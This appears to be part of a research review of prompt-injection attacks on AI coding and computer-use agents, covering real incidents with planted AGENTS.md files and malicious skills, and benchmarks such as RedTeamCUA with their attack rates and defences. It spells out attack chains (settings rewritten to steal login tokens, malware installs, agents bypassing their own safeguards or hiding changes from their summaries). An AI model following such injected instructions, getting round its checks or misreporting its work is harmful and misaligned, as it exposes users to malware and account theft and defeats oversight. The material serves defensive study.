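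An agent could also come across a ClickFix page that criminals made for people. On 2 September 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *Compromised Websites Serving ClickFix Pages* warned of fake checks on hacked websites, many of them built with WordPress. An agent could therefore encounter one on a legitimate site. These pages imitate ordinary human checks, so an agent trained to hand such checks over might stop and ask the user to complete the next step.

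## Malicious files and add-ons found on real machines

Investigators have found attackers' instructions on real machines, in files and add-ons that agents read. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors businesses' AI agents, reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing malware. The agent was following instructions in a text file in the customer's Downloads folder.

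### One file in a Downloads folder

One malicious file was named AGENTS.md. Developers put a file with this name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project, such as how to run its tests. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it was aimed at OpenAI's Codex and led the agent to install a package called function-color. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the package belonged to a malicious campaign on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years, and npm has since removed the package.

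Forever Security observed one file and one blocked installation. The customer's agent was using Downloads as its working folder, as Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports, and Forever Security's software stopped it mid-session. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised website.

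That is plausible because Chrome, Edge and Firefox normally save downloads to this folder without asking where each one should go, so a web page can put a file there without a click. BleepingComputer, a security news site, checked Forever Security's demonstration of this and received a harmless file. The demonstration shows that this is possible, but the customer's file may have arrived another way.

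### What the researchers reproduced

Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, the company's researchers, then opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it a task. Before starting the task, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package. The researchers say Codex ran the code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

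Claude Code was harder to fool and needed a different attack. The researchers wrote their own version of its instruction file and added a request to save a small settings change. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests, and its requests then went to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Each request carried the login token that keeps the user signed in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

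Their server could also pose as the model and send Claude Code commands to run. Normally this would begin the next time Claude Code started in that folder. The file also tried to make Claude Code start a helper agent, which would connect to the server immediately. This let the researchers run code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Clubic reports that Claude Code completed the whole chain in about half of the tests, but Help Net Security's more detailed account gives that figure for the settings change alone.

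The 90% for Codex and the 50% for Claude Code cannot be compared directly, because the first is the share of runs in which code executed and the second is the share in which a settings change exposed the user's account. The most comparable figure for Claude Code is one-fifth, but that attack used a different file and had a different goal.

The press accounts don't give the number of runs, so the uncertainty around a figure like "more than 90%" is unknown. If the researchers had succeeded in 19 of 20 Codex runs, for example, the exact 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 75%.

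The permission settings are also unclear. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a settings change like the one in the test, and the accounts don't show whether anyone did. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman said that agents in the Downloads research had bypassed their own safeguards without asking permission. Some runs must therefore have started with a safeguard on, but he didn't say which one or how often this happened.

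The AI Now Institute was more precise about its attack on the same two products. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) lists the software versions the institute tested and reports that the attack works only in an approval mode the user has to turn on, so readers can tell whether their own setup resembles the one tested.

### Why an instruction file differs from a web page

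Agents should treat a web page only as information, but they are supposed to follow the guidance in an AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat such files as trusted context by design. A model that had learned to ignore every command on a web page could still obey the same command in an instruction file.

NVIDIA tested this in a laboratory with a malicious software library that wrote an AGENTS.md file into Codex's workspace. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. The attacker could already run code through the library, and the file added control over the agent's work and what the agent told the user about it.

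An instruction file also avoids operating-system warnings, because plain text never runs as a program. The agent reads it and issues the commands itself.

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md can't run a command by itself. The model has to issue the command, and Codex then applies its approval rules. Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, however, both have settings that can run a command automatically when a session starts or a folder opens. Vaughan (2026) makes this distinction in an article on Miasma, a worm that targets coding agents' files.

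The Downloads attack got around that limit. The model had to follow the plain instructions only once, because they led Codex to write the attacker's server into settings that load automatically. Deleting the AGENTS.md file afterwards would not have undone the change.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as intended. Their main advice is to keep agents out of the Downloads folder. About half of their customers run a coding agent there at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started from that location. About a quarter of agent sessions also open a browser, so an agent could download the file that later hijacks it. These figures describe how many people could be exposed, but not how many Downloads folders contain a malicious file. Forever Security has reported only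 one.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that Rehberger later connected to his own server, gets new abilities from add-ons called skills, which are usually text files with instructions, links and setup steps. In *From magic to malware*, a post for the password-manager company 1Password, Meller (2026) described malware in what was then the most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's main marketplace. The skill offered a connection to Twitter.

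The malware arrived through the setup instructions, in a sequence that AppleInsider describes:

1. The skill claimed to need another piece of software and gave links for installing it.
2. The links led to the attackers' sites, and the setup process called for a shell command.
3. The command decoded and ran hidden code, which downloaded a second script.
4. The script installed a Mac program and removed the quarantine mark that prompts macOS to check downloaded software.

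The program was an infostealer, which collects passwords, login sessions and developers' access keys.

AppleInsider writes that users followed the links and ran the commands themselves. In that case the skill worked much like a ClickFix page, and the agent's access to the computer hardly mattered. But the security company Trend Micro analysed 39 similar skills and found that OpenClaw could also visit the site, fetch the installation instructions and carry them out itself if the model complied.

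OpenClaw recognised the trick and stopped when it was running Claude Opus 4.5, but with the older GPT-4o it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. The malware then displayed a fake dialog asking for the Mac's password, so the attackers still needed a person to enter it, even when the agent had installed the program.

In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist tested the assistant on his own machine by emailing it a request to download and run a script. The assistant ran the script without objection when it used the small open model Qwen3, but asked for confirmation when it used GPT-5-Nano.

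Malicious skills were common in the marketplaces, but how many machines they infected is less clear. Levi audited ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and found nine malicious skills from a single attacker, with about 6,880 downloads in total. Trend Micro counted more than 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub. A download doesn't always lead to an infection. Meller downloaded the Twitter skill to examine it, and some users' models presumably refused the setup step, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Trend Micro's test.

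### Machines on which the code ran

The security company Field Effect reports that malware infected a customer's Mac through an agent. On 23 April 2026, a Cursor session running Claude Code on the Mac downloaded a file, made it executable and ran it. The file installed AMOS, the infostealer family that Trend Micro found in the OpenClaw skills. The malware uploaded the stolen data less than two minutes after the first download, then installed an implant that would start automatically.

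The agent executed all of the malicious commands, but Field Effect thinks someone tricked the user into prompting it to do so. The attackers' domain had previously served fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code in a ClickFix-style campaign. The user apparently asked the agent to run the command instead of pasting it into a terminal. If so, this wasn't an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from the agent's own user. The user also seems to have supplied the Mac's password when the malware prompted for it.

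CodingEagles' *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a case closer to a true hijacking, in which a malicious npm package used prompt injection to take over the team's coding agent and spread harmful code across at least eight projects. CodingEagles links the package to PolinRider, a campaign associated with North Korea. This is the victim's own account and appears to have no outside confirmation, so it deserves less weight than an independently investigated case.

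An experiment on corporate networks gives firmer evidence that agents install unknown software on real machines. Alon Hertz and other researchers studied the documentation that companies publish for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms, and that the documentation on 120 of them referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

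The researchers registered some of these names and published harmless packages that contacted them when installed. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that these records linked the installations to Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

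The agents in this experiment followed genuine documentation that contained a mistake, not an injected instruction. A criminal could have registered the same names first. The records tie an agent to the installation but wouldn't show whether an employee had approved the command.

### Live pages that contain injections

Researchers who search the web find many more prompt injections than investigators find on victims' machines. Unit 42's report of 3 March 2026 documented 22 techniques for building them, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The security company Forcepoint found ten injections with goals that included fraud, deleting data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Zscaler found two campaigns, one of which posed as software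 documentation, which a coding agent might well look up.

These counts of pages and techniques show that people are trying to attack agents, but not how many agents followed the instructions or how many machines attackers compromised. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani adds that the impact depends on the agent's privileges, and calls an AI browser that can only summarise pages "low-risk".

The counts could also be too low. Google's search covered 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month but left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Li and colleagues used Reddit, a social media site, to lead Claude to their malicious page.

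### Which agents, and whose customers

The Forever Security, Field Effect and CodingEagles cases all involved coding agents, which read files and other text and issue shell commands. OpenClaw can operate a browser, but it reads its skills as text. There appears to be no public case in which an agent read an attacker's instruction from a screenshot and then ran malware on a victim's machine. The evidence for that attack comes from demonstrations and controlled tests.

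But the products overlap, so someone who uses Codex or Claude Code to operate the screen may also be exposed to malicious instruction files.

*Fake AI, real malware* gives a rough sense of how common these attacks are among customers of the security company Sophos. Sophos reviewed cases from July 2025 to June 2026 and found 38 in which an attack involved AI. In 30 of them, the attackers impersonated AI software, most often Claude, to infect people who wanted to install it. Two others involved malicious packages that had run on customers' machines, but Sophos couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had installed them. It had no confirmed case of an agent starting an infection. For now, criminals seem to gain much more from the popularity of AI products than from hijacking agents.

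That conclusion rests on what security companies notice. Field Effect warns that malicious commands are hard to pick out in an agent session because coding agents normally download scripts and read many files quickly. Detections can also be false alarms. Of the 86 cases that Sophos had originally tagged for AI involvement, 25 turned out to be harmless developer tools.

These companies also see only their own customers, and they sell protection against the attacks they describe. Forever Security's customers pay to have their agents monitored, so they probably use agents more than most businesses do, and the share who run them in Downloads may be different elsewhere. The researchers say nobody needs to buy anything to act on their advice, but the rates come from the company's own tests, and BleepingComputer checked only the delivery of the file. Cybersecurity Dive ran 1Password's account of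 the OpenClaw skill as sponsored content, so its appearance there isn't independent confirmation.

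## A controlled test of web text that causes harm on the desktop

Liao and colleagues at Ohio State University built RedTeamCUA, the source of the forum example, to measure how often text on a website leads an agent to damage the computer or leak its files. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, and the March 2026 version covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike most people who publish demonstrations, they counted failures as well as successes.

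### The machine and the websites

Earlier test environments rarely had both a desktop and safe websites. OSWorld, a widely used test of computer skills, runs a full desktop in a virtual machine, but its browser reaches the live internet, where an attack could harm real sites. WebArena has isolated copies of websites but no desktop. Liao and colleagues combined the two by running their agent on an Ubuntu Linux machine whose browser opens private copies of a Reddit-like forum, the chat service RocketChat and the file store OwnCloud. They can reset the machine to a saved state after each test.

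The nine user tasks are divided equally between installing software, changing a setting and setting up a project. In each, the agent must find instructions on a website and carry them out on the desktop. For example, one user wants a Python package described in a forum post, and another wants to download a dataset by following a shared guide.

The attacker has 24 possible goals, which fall under three headings that security engineers use:

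- Confidentiality (5 goals): sending one of the user's files to the attacker.
- Integrity (14 goals): deleting files, altering them, or locking them in a password-protected archive.
- Availability (5 goals): filling the disk, opening programs until the machine slows down, or stopping a service.

The test pairs each user task with each attacker goal, which makes 216 combinations. Each combination has four variants, because the user's request can be vague or specific and the injected instruction can be in plain language or code, for a total of 864 cases.

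The attacker can write only where ordinary users can. All the injections follow one template, which presents the harmful step as a requirement of the user's task and then gives the genuine instructions.

None of the 24 goals involves fetching a program, so RedTeamCUA tests whether an agent carries out an attacker's step but doesn't test the download or the connection to a command-and-control server. The goal closest to a takeover is to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine remotely. If the machine accepts remote logins, the attacker could then log in without installing an implant. An injection that fetched a program might succeed more often than these, because installing software already fits the agents' tasks, or less often, because Claude refused a shell download in Rehberger's 2024 test.

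Some features of the set-up help the attacker. The researchers gave the agents the machine's administrator password and told them to use it whenever they needed it, so the password requirement did not block an injected command to stop a system service. In the chat tasks, the user tells the agent that a named colleague is an IT specialist it should ask for help, and the injection arrives as that colleague's reply. The chat results therefore apply better to attacks by a dishonest colleague or through a stolen account than to attacks by a stranger.

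The injections also name particular files, whose names a real attacker would have to guess. Liao and colleagues reply that a script can't check whether an unnamed file has gone missing, that many people have a file called something like contacts.csv, and that some of the targets are system files with standard names.

### Two starting points and two measures

To keep navigation failures like GPT-4o's out of the results, Liao and colleagues created a setting called decoupled evaluation, in which a script opens the page with the injection and the agent starts there with a limit of ten steps. This separates the agent's resistance to the attack from its ability to navigate. In the other setting, end-to-end evaluation, the agent starts at the beginning of the task and has 50 steps.

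The test measures both how often attacks succeed and how often agents attempt them. For the attack success rate, a script checks the machine afterwards to see whether the file is gone or the service has stopped. For the attempt rate, GPT-4o reads the agent's output and judges whether the agent tried, or meant to try, to do what the attacker wanted. An agent that sets out to send a file but can't work the upload button counts only toward the attempt rate.

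The attempt rate is the less reliable measure. Liao and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using a language model to judge attack success, since an injection could mislead the judge too, and the same concern applies to their attempt rate. But it does show how many attacks failed only because the agent made mistakes carrying them out, which the script can't detect.

The agents ran in the researchers' own software, not in commercial products. GPT-4o translated each action from the specialised computer-use models into a form the test machine could run. Today's desktop products have limits that this set-up lacked, such as Anthropic's rule that Claude can't type into a terminal through screen control.

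### Results when the agent starts at the injection

Attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 42.9% of the time against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rate, at 7.6% with its built-in checks and 30.9% when a simulated user approved everything. Attempt rates were higher for every agent and reached 92.5% for GPT-4o.

The difference between attempts and successes depends heavily on the kind of harm. The table pools the figures for the three websites.

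| Harm | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: attempt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 10% | 87% | 9% | 62% |
| Integrity | 92% | 96% | 57% | 65% |
| Availability | 51% | 88% | 38% | 65% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to do what the attacker wanted about equally often for all three kinds of harm. When it tried, it usually succeeded in damaging files but seldom in stealing them. Deleting a file takes one command, whereas stealing one means finding it, reading it and posting its contents to a website, all within ten steps. The low rate of successful theft is therefore weak evidence that the agent was cautious, and a more capable agent, or the same agent with more steps, would probably leak more.

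Every successful file theft in this setting went through the chat service rather than the forum or the file store. On the chat service, the agent only had to put the file's contents into a message.

Chat was the most dangerous platform overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 50% there, compared with 41% on the file store and 38% on the forum. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents trust direct messages more than public comments, and that sending data is natural in a chat. The user also introduced the colleague as a specialist, which may matter as much as either of those reasons.

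The wording of the user's request also affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, which was 47.5% with vague requests and 38.5% with specific ones. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. In a separate test, the user asked the agent only to report the instructions, without running the commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell to zero, while GPT-4o still carried out 37% of the attacks. Asking for a report looks much safer, at least with Claude, but the agent's answer could still include the attacker's step, and a trusting user might run it.

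Agents damaged ordinary files most often, private ones nearly as often, and system files least. Liao and colleagues think the agents may recognise that system files are important. If so, they don't recognise the importance of a file named as a bank statement, which many users would miss more than a system file.

The results are less consistent on whether attacks work better written as code or as plain language. Liao and colleagues report that code worked better in shared documents and plain language worked better in chat. With GPT-4o, however, plain language worked better in shared documents, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

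A victim might not notice the attack, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the user's own task, such as installing a package or changing a setting, in 96% of cases despite the injection.

Liao and colleagues also gave the agents an accessibility tree, a text description of the screen used by programs such as screen readers, alongside the screenshot. GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 66.2% to 54.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 42.9% to 38.7%. The researchers suspect that models spot an injection more easily as text than as part of a picture. Attempt rates also fell, which supports this explanation. But the share of users' tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed fell too, from 96% to 84%, so part of the improvement may be due to a general loss of competence.

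The published percentages are consistent with 834 cases, 30 fewer than the full benchmark. The missing cases are in the file-store and chat tests. With them included, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate would be 41.4% if it had fallen for none of the 30 and 44.9% if it had fallen for all of them.

### What a rate of 42.9% means for a single run

Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded. The 42.9% figure is therefore the share of cases in which the attack worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at least once. The success rate for a single run is lower, and it matters more to a user whose agent reads a malicious post once.

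A case counts as a success if any of its three runs succeeds, so the 42.9% success rate could correspond to an average rate per run anywhere from 14.3% to 42.9%. It would be 14.3% if every successful case succeeded in only one run, and 42.9% if every successful case succeeded in all three.

The paper's appendix narrows this down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave way in at least two runs in 32.5% of cases, and in all three runs in 21.6%. A case with one successful run counts towards only the first of the three percentages, a case with two counts towards two of them, and a case with three counts towards them all. Adding the percentages and dividing by the number of runs therefore gives the average rate per run:

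(42.9% + 32.5% + 21.6%) / 3 ≈ 32.3%

The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 54.3%, compared with its headline rate of 66.2%. The counting rule inflates both headline rates, but by much less than the threefold maximum.

The successes were also concentrated in certain cases. If every case had the same 32.3% chance of succeeding in each run, independently of the others, about 69% of cases would be expected to succeed at least once in three runs (1 − (1 − 0.323)³). Only 42.9% did, and about half of those succeeded every time. Repeating an unchanged injection after it has failed is therefore less likely to work than the 32.3% average might suggest, while an injection that has worked once is likely to work again.

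### Results from the beginning of the task

The attack is easier when the agent starts on the malicious page, so Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the cases end to end. They inspected each run by hand to see where the attack stopped. The table gives their counts for the Claude models.

| Model | Never reached the injection | Ignored it | Tried but failed | Stopped suddenly | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded |
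|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The rate rose to 83% mainly because the models got better at using a computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the injection in 15 tasks and failed to finish the attack in seven more, whereas Opus 4.5 failed to reach it in two and failed to finish in one. When they reached the injection, both models attempted the attack about nine times in ten (32 of 35 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 of 44 for Opus 4.5).

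Opus 4.6 was at least as capable as Opus 4.5, and it reached the injection every time. In 25 of the 50 tasks it recognised the attack, described it as an attack in its reasoning and went on with the user's task. Opus 4.5 had done this in three. In the other 25 tasks Opus 4.6 carried out the attack in full, so clumsiness no longer protected the user at all.

Liao and colleagues warned that more capable agents could be more dangerous unless defences improved with them. The figures for Opus 4.5 support this warning, and those for Opus 4.6 suggest that defences can at least partly catch up within one model release.

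With 50 tasks, the difference in the table between 48% for Opus 4 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5 could easily be due to chance. The rise to 83% and the fall back to 50% are probably too large to be due to chance.

The counts also have gaps. The rate for Opus 4.5 covers only 46 of the 50 tasks, and including the other four would put it between 76% and 84%, depending on their outcomes. The outcomes for Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47, although the paper gives its rate out of 50. Sonnet 4.5 stopped without explanation in ten tasks, and the researchers give no cause. If a safety mechanism ended those runs, Sonnet 4.5 was better protected than the single recognised attack suggests.

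It is unclear whether the any-of-three rule applies to this end-to-end table, which lacks the breakdown that settled the question for the first setting. Liao and colleagues state the rule when they describe the first setting, and this table gives one outcome per task, which suggests a single run. But their project page lists three runs per task in a set-up that includes Opus 4, which they tested only end to end. If each task had one run, Opus 4.5's 83% is a rate per run. If each had three, its average rate per run could be as low as 28%.

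The study's abstract on the conference site gives a lower maximum end-to-end rate, 50%, presumably because Liao and colleagues wrote it before testing Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

*Invisible Ink Threats (2026)*, which proposes a different kind of attack, argues that attacks like those in RedTeamCUA would fail in practice because current models ask the user to confirm risky steps. The Claude agents in these tests had no confirmation step, so their rates describe agents acting without user approval. The objection is fair to that extent, but it assumes that the agent asks at the right moment and that the user reads the question.

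### Fifty tasks chosen because they had worked

Liao and colleagues chose the 50 end-to-end tasks because attacks on them had succeeded most often across the agents in the first setting, so the tasks were not meant to be a representative sample.

The choice of tasks alone more than doubled the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model started at the injection, the rate was 42.9% over the whole benchmark and 100% on these 50 tasks. The setting and the counting rule were the same for both figures.

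Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were not used in the selection. Their high rates show that attacks which worked on older models also worked on newer ones, but not how the two newer models would do on the full set.

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) later drew 50 of RedTeamCUA's forum cases at random and ran the same fixed injection against three newer models. The attack succeeded in 16% of these cases on Opus 4.6, compared with 50% on the hand-picked tasks.

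Selection probably explains most of that gap, but the two tests differ in other ways. Xiong and colleagues used only the forum, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also done better than in chat. They also counted an attack as successful only if the agent finished the user's task. This stricter rule may have made little difference, since Liao and colleagues found no end-to-end run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Operator in which the attack succeeded and the user's task failed.

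The rates were lower still for the more recent models in that test, at 4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 50 cases, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to newer models immediately detecting the injection's urgent, commanding style. A low rate on this benchmark may therefore mean only that a model recognises one well-known template.

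Even the randomly drawn cases can't be used to estimate how often agents are hijacked in everyday use, because each includes an injection matched to the user's task.

### Defences added to the agents

Liao and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to test four defences that a developer could add.

Two of them try to detect the injection before the agent acts on it. LlamaFirewall includes a small classifier trained to recognise text that manipulates a model, and it flagged none of the 50 pages. PromptArmor uses a general language model to look for injections, and its best result was 30%, with GPT-4o on screenshots. GPT-4.1 caught 28% of the injections when it read the page as text but only 2% when it looked at a screenshot, while GPT-4o did better with the screenshot. A developer who tested only one combination of model and input could easily have misjudged the method.

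The injections are hard to detect partly because they resemble the genuine advice around them. For example, a detector could not judge a reply that tells people to remove a conflicting folder without checking whether the folder really conflicts with anything.

The third defence was an extra line in the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, telling the agent to watch for malicious content and keep to the user's request. It cut attack success by nearly half, but about 50% of the attacks still worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Operator without its checks. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tasks. When researchers select cases for their high success rates, the rates tend to fall on a second test even if nothing else changes. If the comparison used the original runs as its baseline, the measured drop would include this fall as well as any effect of the extra instruction.

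The fourth was Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to prioritize the user's instructions over text it reads elsewhere. It attempted 52% of the attacks and completed 32%. It also had the lowest completion rate on users' tasks when there was no attack, at 68%, so its lower rate of completed attacks partly reflects limited ability. It reads only text, so the researchers gave it a description of the screen instead of a screenshot.

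Two later defences have done much better on tasks from RedTeamCUA, and both work differently from a detector that scans the page. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, which intercepts each action before it runs and checks whether it serves the user's request. Obvious steps pass a quick check. For anything else, a language model examines the screen for planted instructions, predicts what the action would do and compares that with the user's goal. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction explains why and lets the agent try again.

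DeAction cut attack success by more than 90% and maintained or improved performance on ordinary tasks. It shares several authors with RedTeamCUA, so an outside test would be useful. DeAction relies on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. On a separate set of 2,264 human-labelled actions, its best version caught about 77% of those that departed from the user's request, and about one in ten of its alarms was false.

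*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes software that keeps injections away from the model that acts, so the defence doesn't rely on that model's judgement of them. The software masks the screen and shows the acting model only the parts that outsiders can't change, such as menus and toolbars. A second model, which can't act, reads the rest. In the forum task, the second model might find the name of the package. The acting model never receives the attacker's extra step, and it receives the package name only if the name matches an expectation formed from trusted sources, such as its own knowledge of Python packages.

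No attack succeeded on an adapted version of the RedTeamCUA tasks. The agent completed 86.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 18.5% for CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that hides the screen from the planning model altogether. Both agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

The protection depends on the user listing trusted websites and contacts beforehand, and on those sites not being compromised. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks on trusted sites, so their test does not cover a fake verification page on a trusted site that has been hacked.

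## Other benchmarks and why their rates differ

Xiong and colleagues' fixed injection failed against Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 50 forum cases. In *Invisible Ink Threats*, the same model tried to follow injections in 90.5% of cases when the user's request was vague. Both studies used nearly the same injection template and similar websites, but they differed in what the injection asked for and how they counted success. These two differences explain much of the variation in published rates.

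### Instructions in plain sight

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a chat service and an email inbox. The attacker controls a pop-up on the first three sites and a message on the other two. The attacker's instructions are visible on screen, but the benchmark assumes the user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

In 219 of the 306 cases, the agent works in a container with local files and a shell, and in the other 87 it is confined to a browser. Most of the attacker's goals concern files, such as uploading a document or copying bank details into a form. In 27 of the 219 cases, the agent is told to fetch a script and run it, but Cao and colleagues don't report a separate rate for these.

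Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the attack in 47.8% of the Amazon cases and completed it in 31.7%. On the BBC pages, it attempted the attack in 19.4% of cases and completed it in 16.7%. The user's request probably explains part of the gap. The Amazon user wants the cheapest glasses, while the BBC user wants a news summary, which requires no files or personal details. Cao and colleagues also found that, on the same email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails and in 16.7% when asked for a summary.

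Claude 3.7 Sonnet also behaved differently in different software. On Amazon, it completed every attack in Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, but fewer in Anthropic's software. Cao and colleagues credit the lower rate to safety training and an extra layer of defence, but training can't explain the difference because the model was the same in both. On the chat service, Claude attempted more attacks in Anthropic's software (59.0%) than in Browser Use (23.3%). The two sets of cases also had different goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence layer.

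In VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues average three runs of each case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 30% of the attacks when each site is weighted by its number of cases. The comparable figure from Liao and colleagues is the average per run, about 32%. Their 42.9% rate is higher because it counts a case as a success if any of three runs succeeds. Most of the apparent gap between the two benchmarks therefore comes from the counting rule, although the close match between 30% and 32% may be a coincidence, because the sites and goals differ.

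### When a language model is the judge

In VPI-Bench, three language models review a log of the agent's actions, along with descriptions of the user's task and the attacker's. Their majority vote determines whether the agent attempted the attack and whether it completed it. Cao and colleagues checked these votes by labelling 100 logs by hand, and the votes matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

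OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, also uses a language model as its judge. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 150 tasks that cover malicious user requests, the agent's own mistakes, and injections, in which the attacker controls content that the agent meets while working. Ding and colleagues reran the whole benchmark and got overall rates of 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates combine all three kinds of task, so they don't show how often injections succeeded or how often an agent ran an attacker's code.

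A judge that reads the agent's log may also read the injected instruction, in a screenshot or where the agent quotes it. Suppose the attacker claims in the planted forum reply that an extra step is necessary for the installation. The judge could treat the step as necessary, as the agent did, and record a successful attack as ordinary work. It could also count an attempt because the agent discusses the attack at length in the log, even though the agent never acted on the instruction.

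Telling the judge which text came from the attacker can reduce the problem. *CoDeL* (2026) does this and also has its judge grade what each step does, regardless of what the agent says about it. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by using a program to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's command. But Ding and colleagues point out that programs can miss harm that takes an unexpected form.

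No published study appears to measure how often injected text misleads a judge. Cao and colleagues' check is reassuring about ordinary injections, but it doesn't cover text written to fool both the agent and the judge. A 5% error rate would matter little for a model that attempts half the attacks, but for a model that almost never attempts one, the errors could outnumber the real successes.

### Attacks made of harmless-looking steps

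StepJack, a 2026 benchmark by Zhan, Rafiey and colleagues, spreads the attacker's goal over several steps. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the attacker controls a series of linked forum posts, each containing a request that looks harmless. The damage comes from carrying out the whole sequence. *Conartist* (2026) adapts the method to RedTeamCUA, which doesn't test downloads.

As with file theft in RedTeamCUA, a low success rate here may only mean that the agent made a mistake partway through the attack. An agent with an independent 90% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only about 66% of the time.

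Splitting a task seems to hide the harm from a model, though the best evidence here comes from a setting in which the agent's own planning software, not an attacker, wrote the steps. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused when it received the user's original request. When they reran the tasks with that request, the harm occurred in 27.9% of them. When they gave Claude the same work as a list of small steps, the figure rose to 79.1%, even though Claude could see the whole list. The increase is probably larger than it would be on a random sample, because Ding and colleagues had chosen tasks on which the split version always led to harm.

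*Invisible Ink Threats* takes a simpler approach and makes the attacker's goal itself look harmless. Its benchmark, II-Bench, has 444 cases on a forum, a file store and a chat service. The attacker can post text on the forum and file store, and a language model plays a malicious colleague on the chat service. Some injections ask the agent to promote the attacker's page, some to send files, and some to download or install software.

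The agent starts at the injection and has ten steps. An attack counts as successful if the agent shows an intention to follow it, even if the agent never completes it, so the published "attack success rate" is an attempt rate. The main paper doesn't explain how its researchers identified intent. With vague requests, the rates ranged from 51.8% for GPT-5.1 to 90.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 75.2%. More specific requests lowered the rate for all seven models.

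In a follow-up test, four of the agents could consult a simulated user, a language model playing a novice. This raised the attempt rate in all eight comparisons, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate on the forum doubled from 21.2% to 42.4%. The simulated user answered yes to between 54.5% and 83.3% of the agents' questions, depending on the agent and the site. Three non-experts who answered the same questions said yes to between 68.5% and 77.1%.

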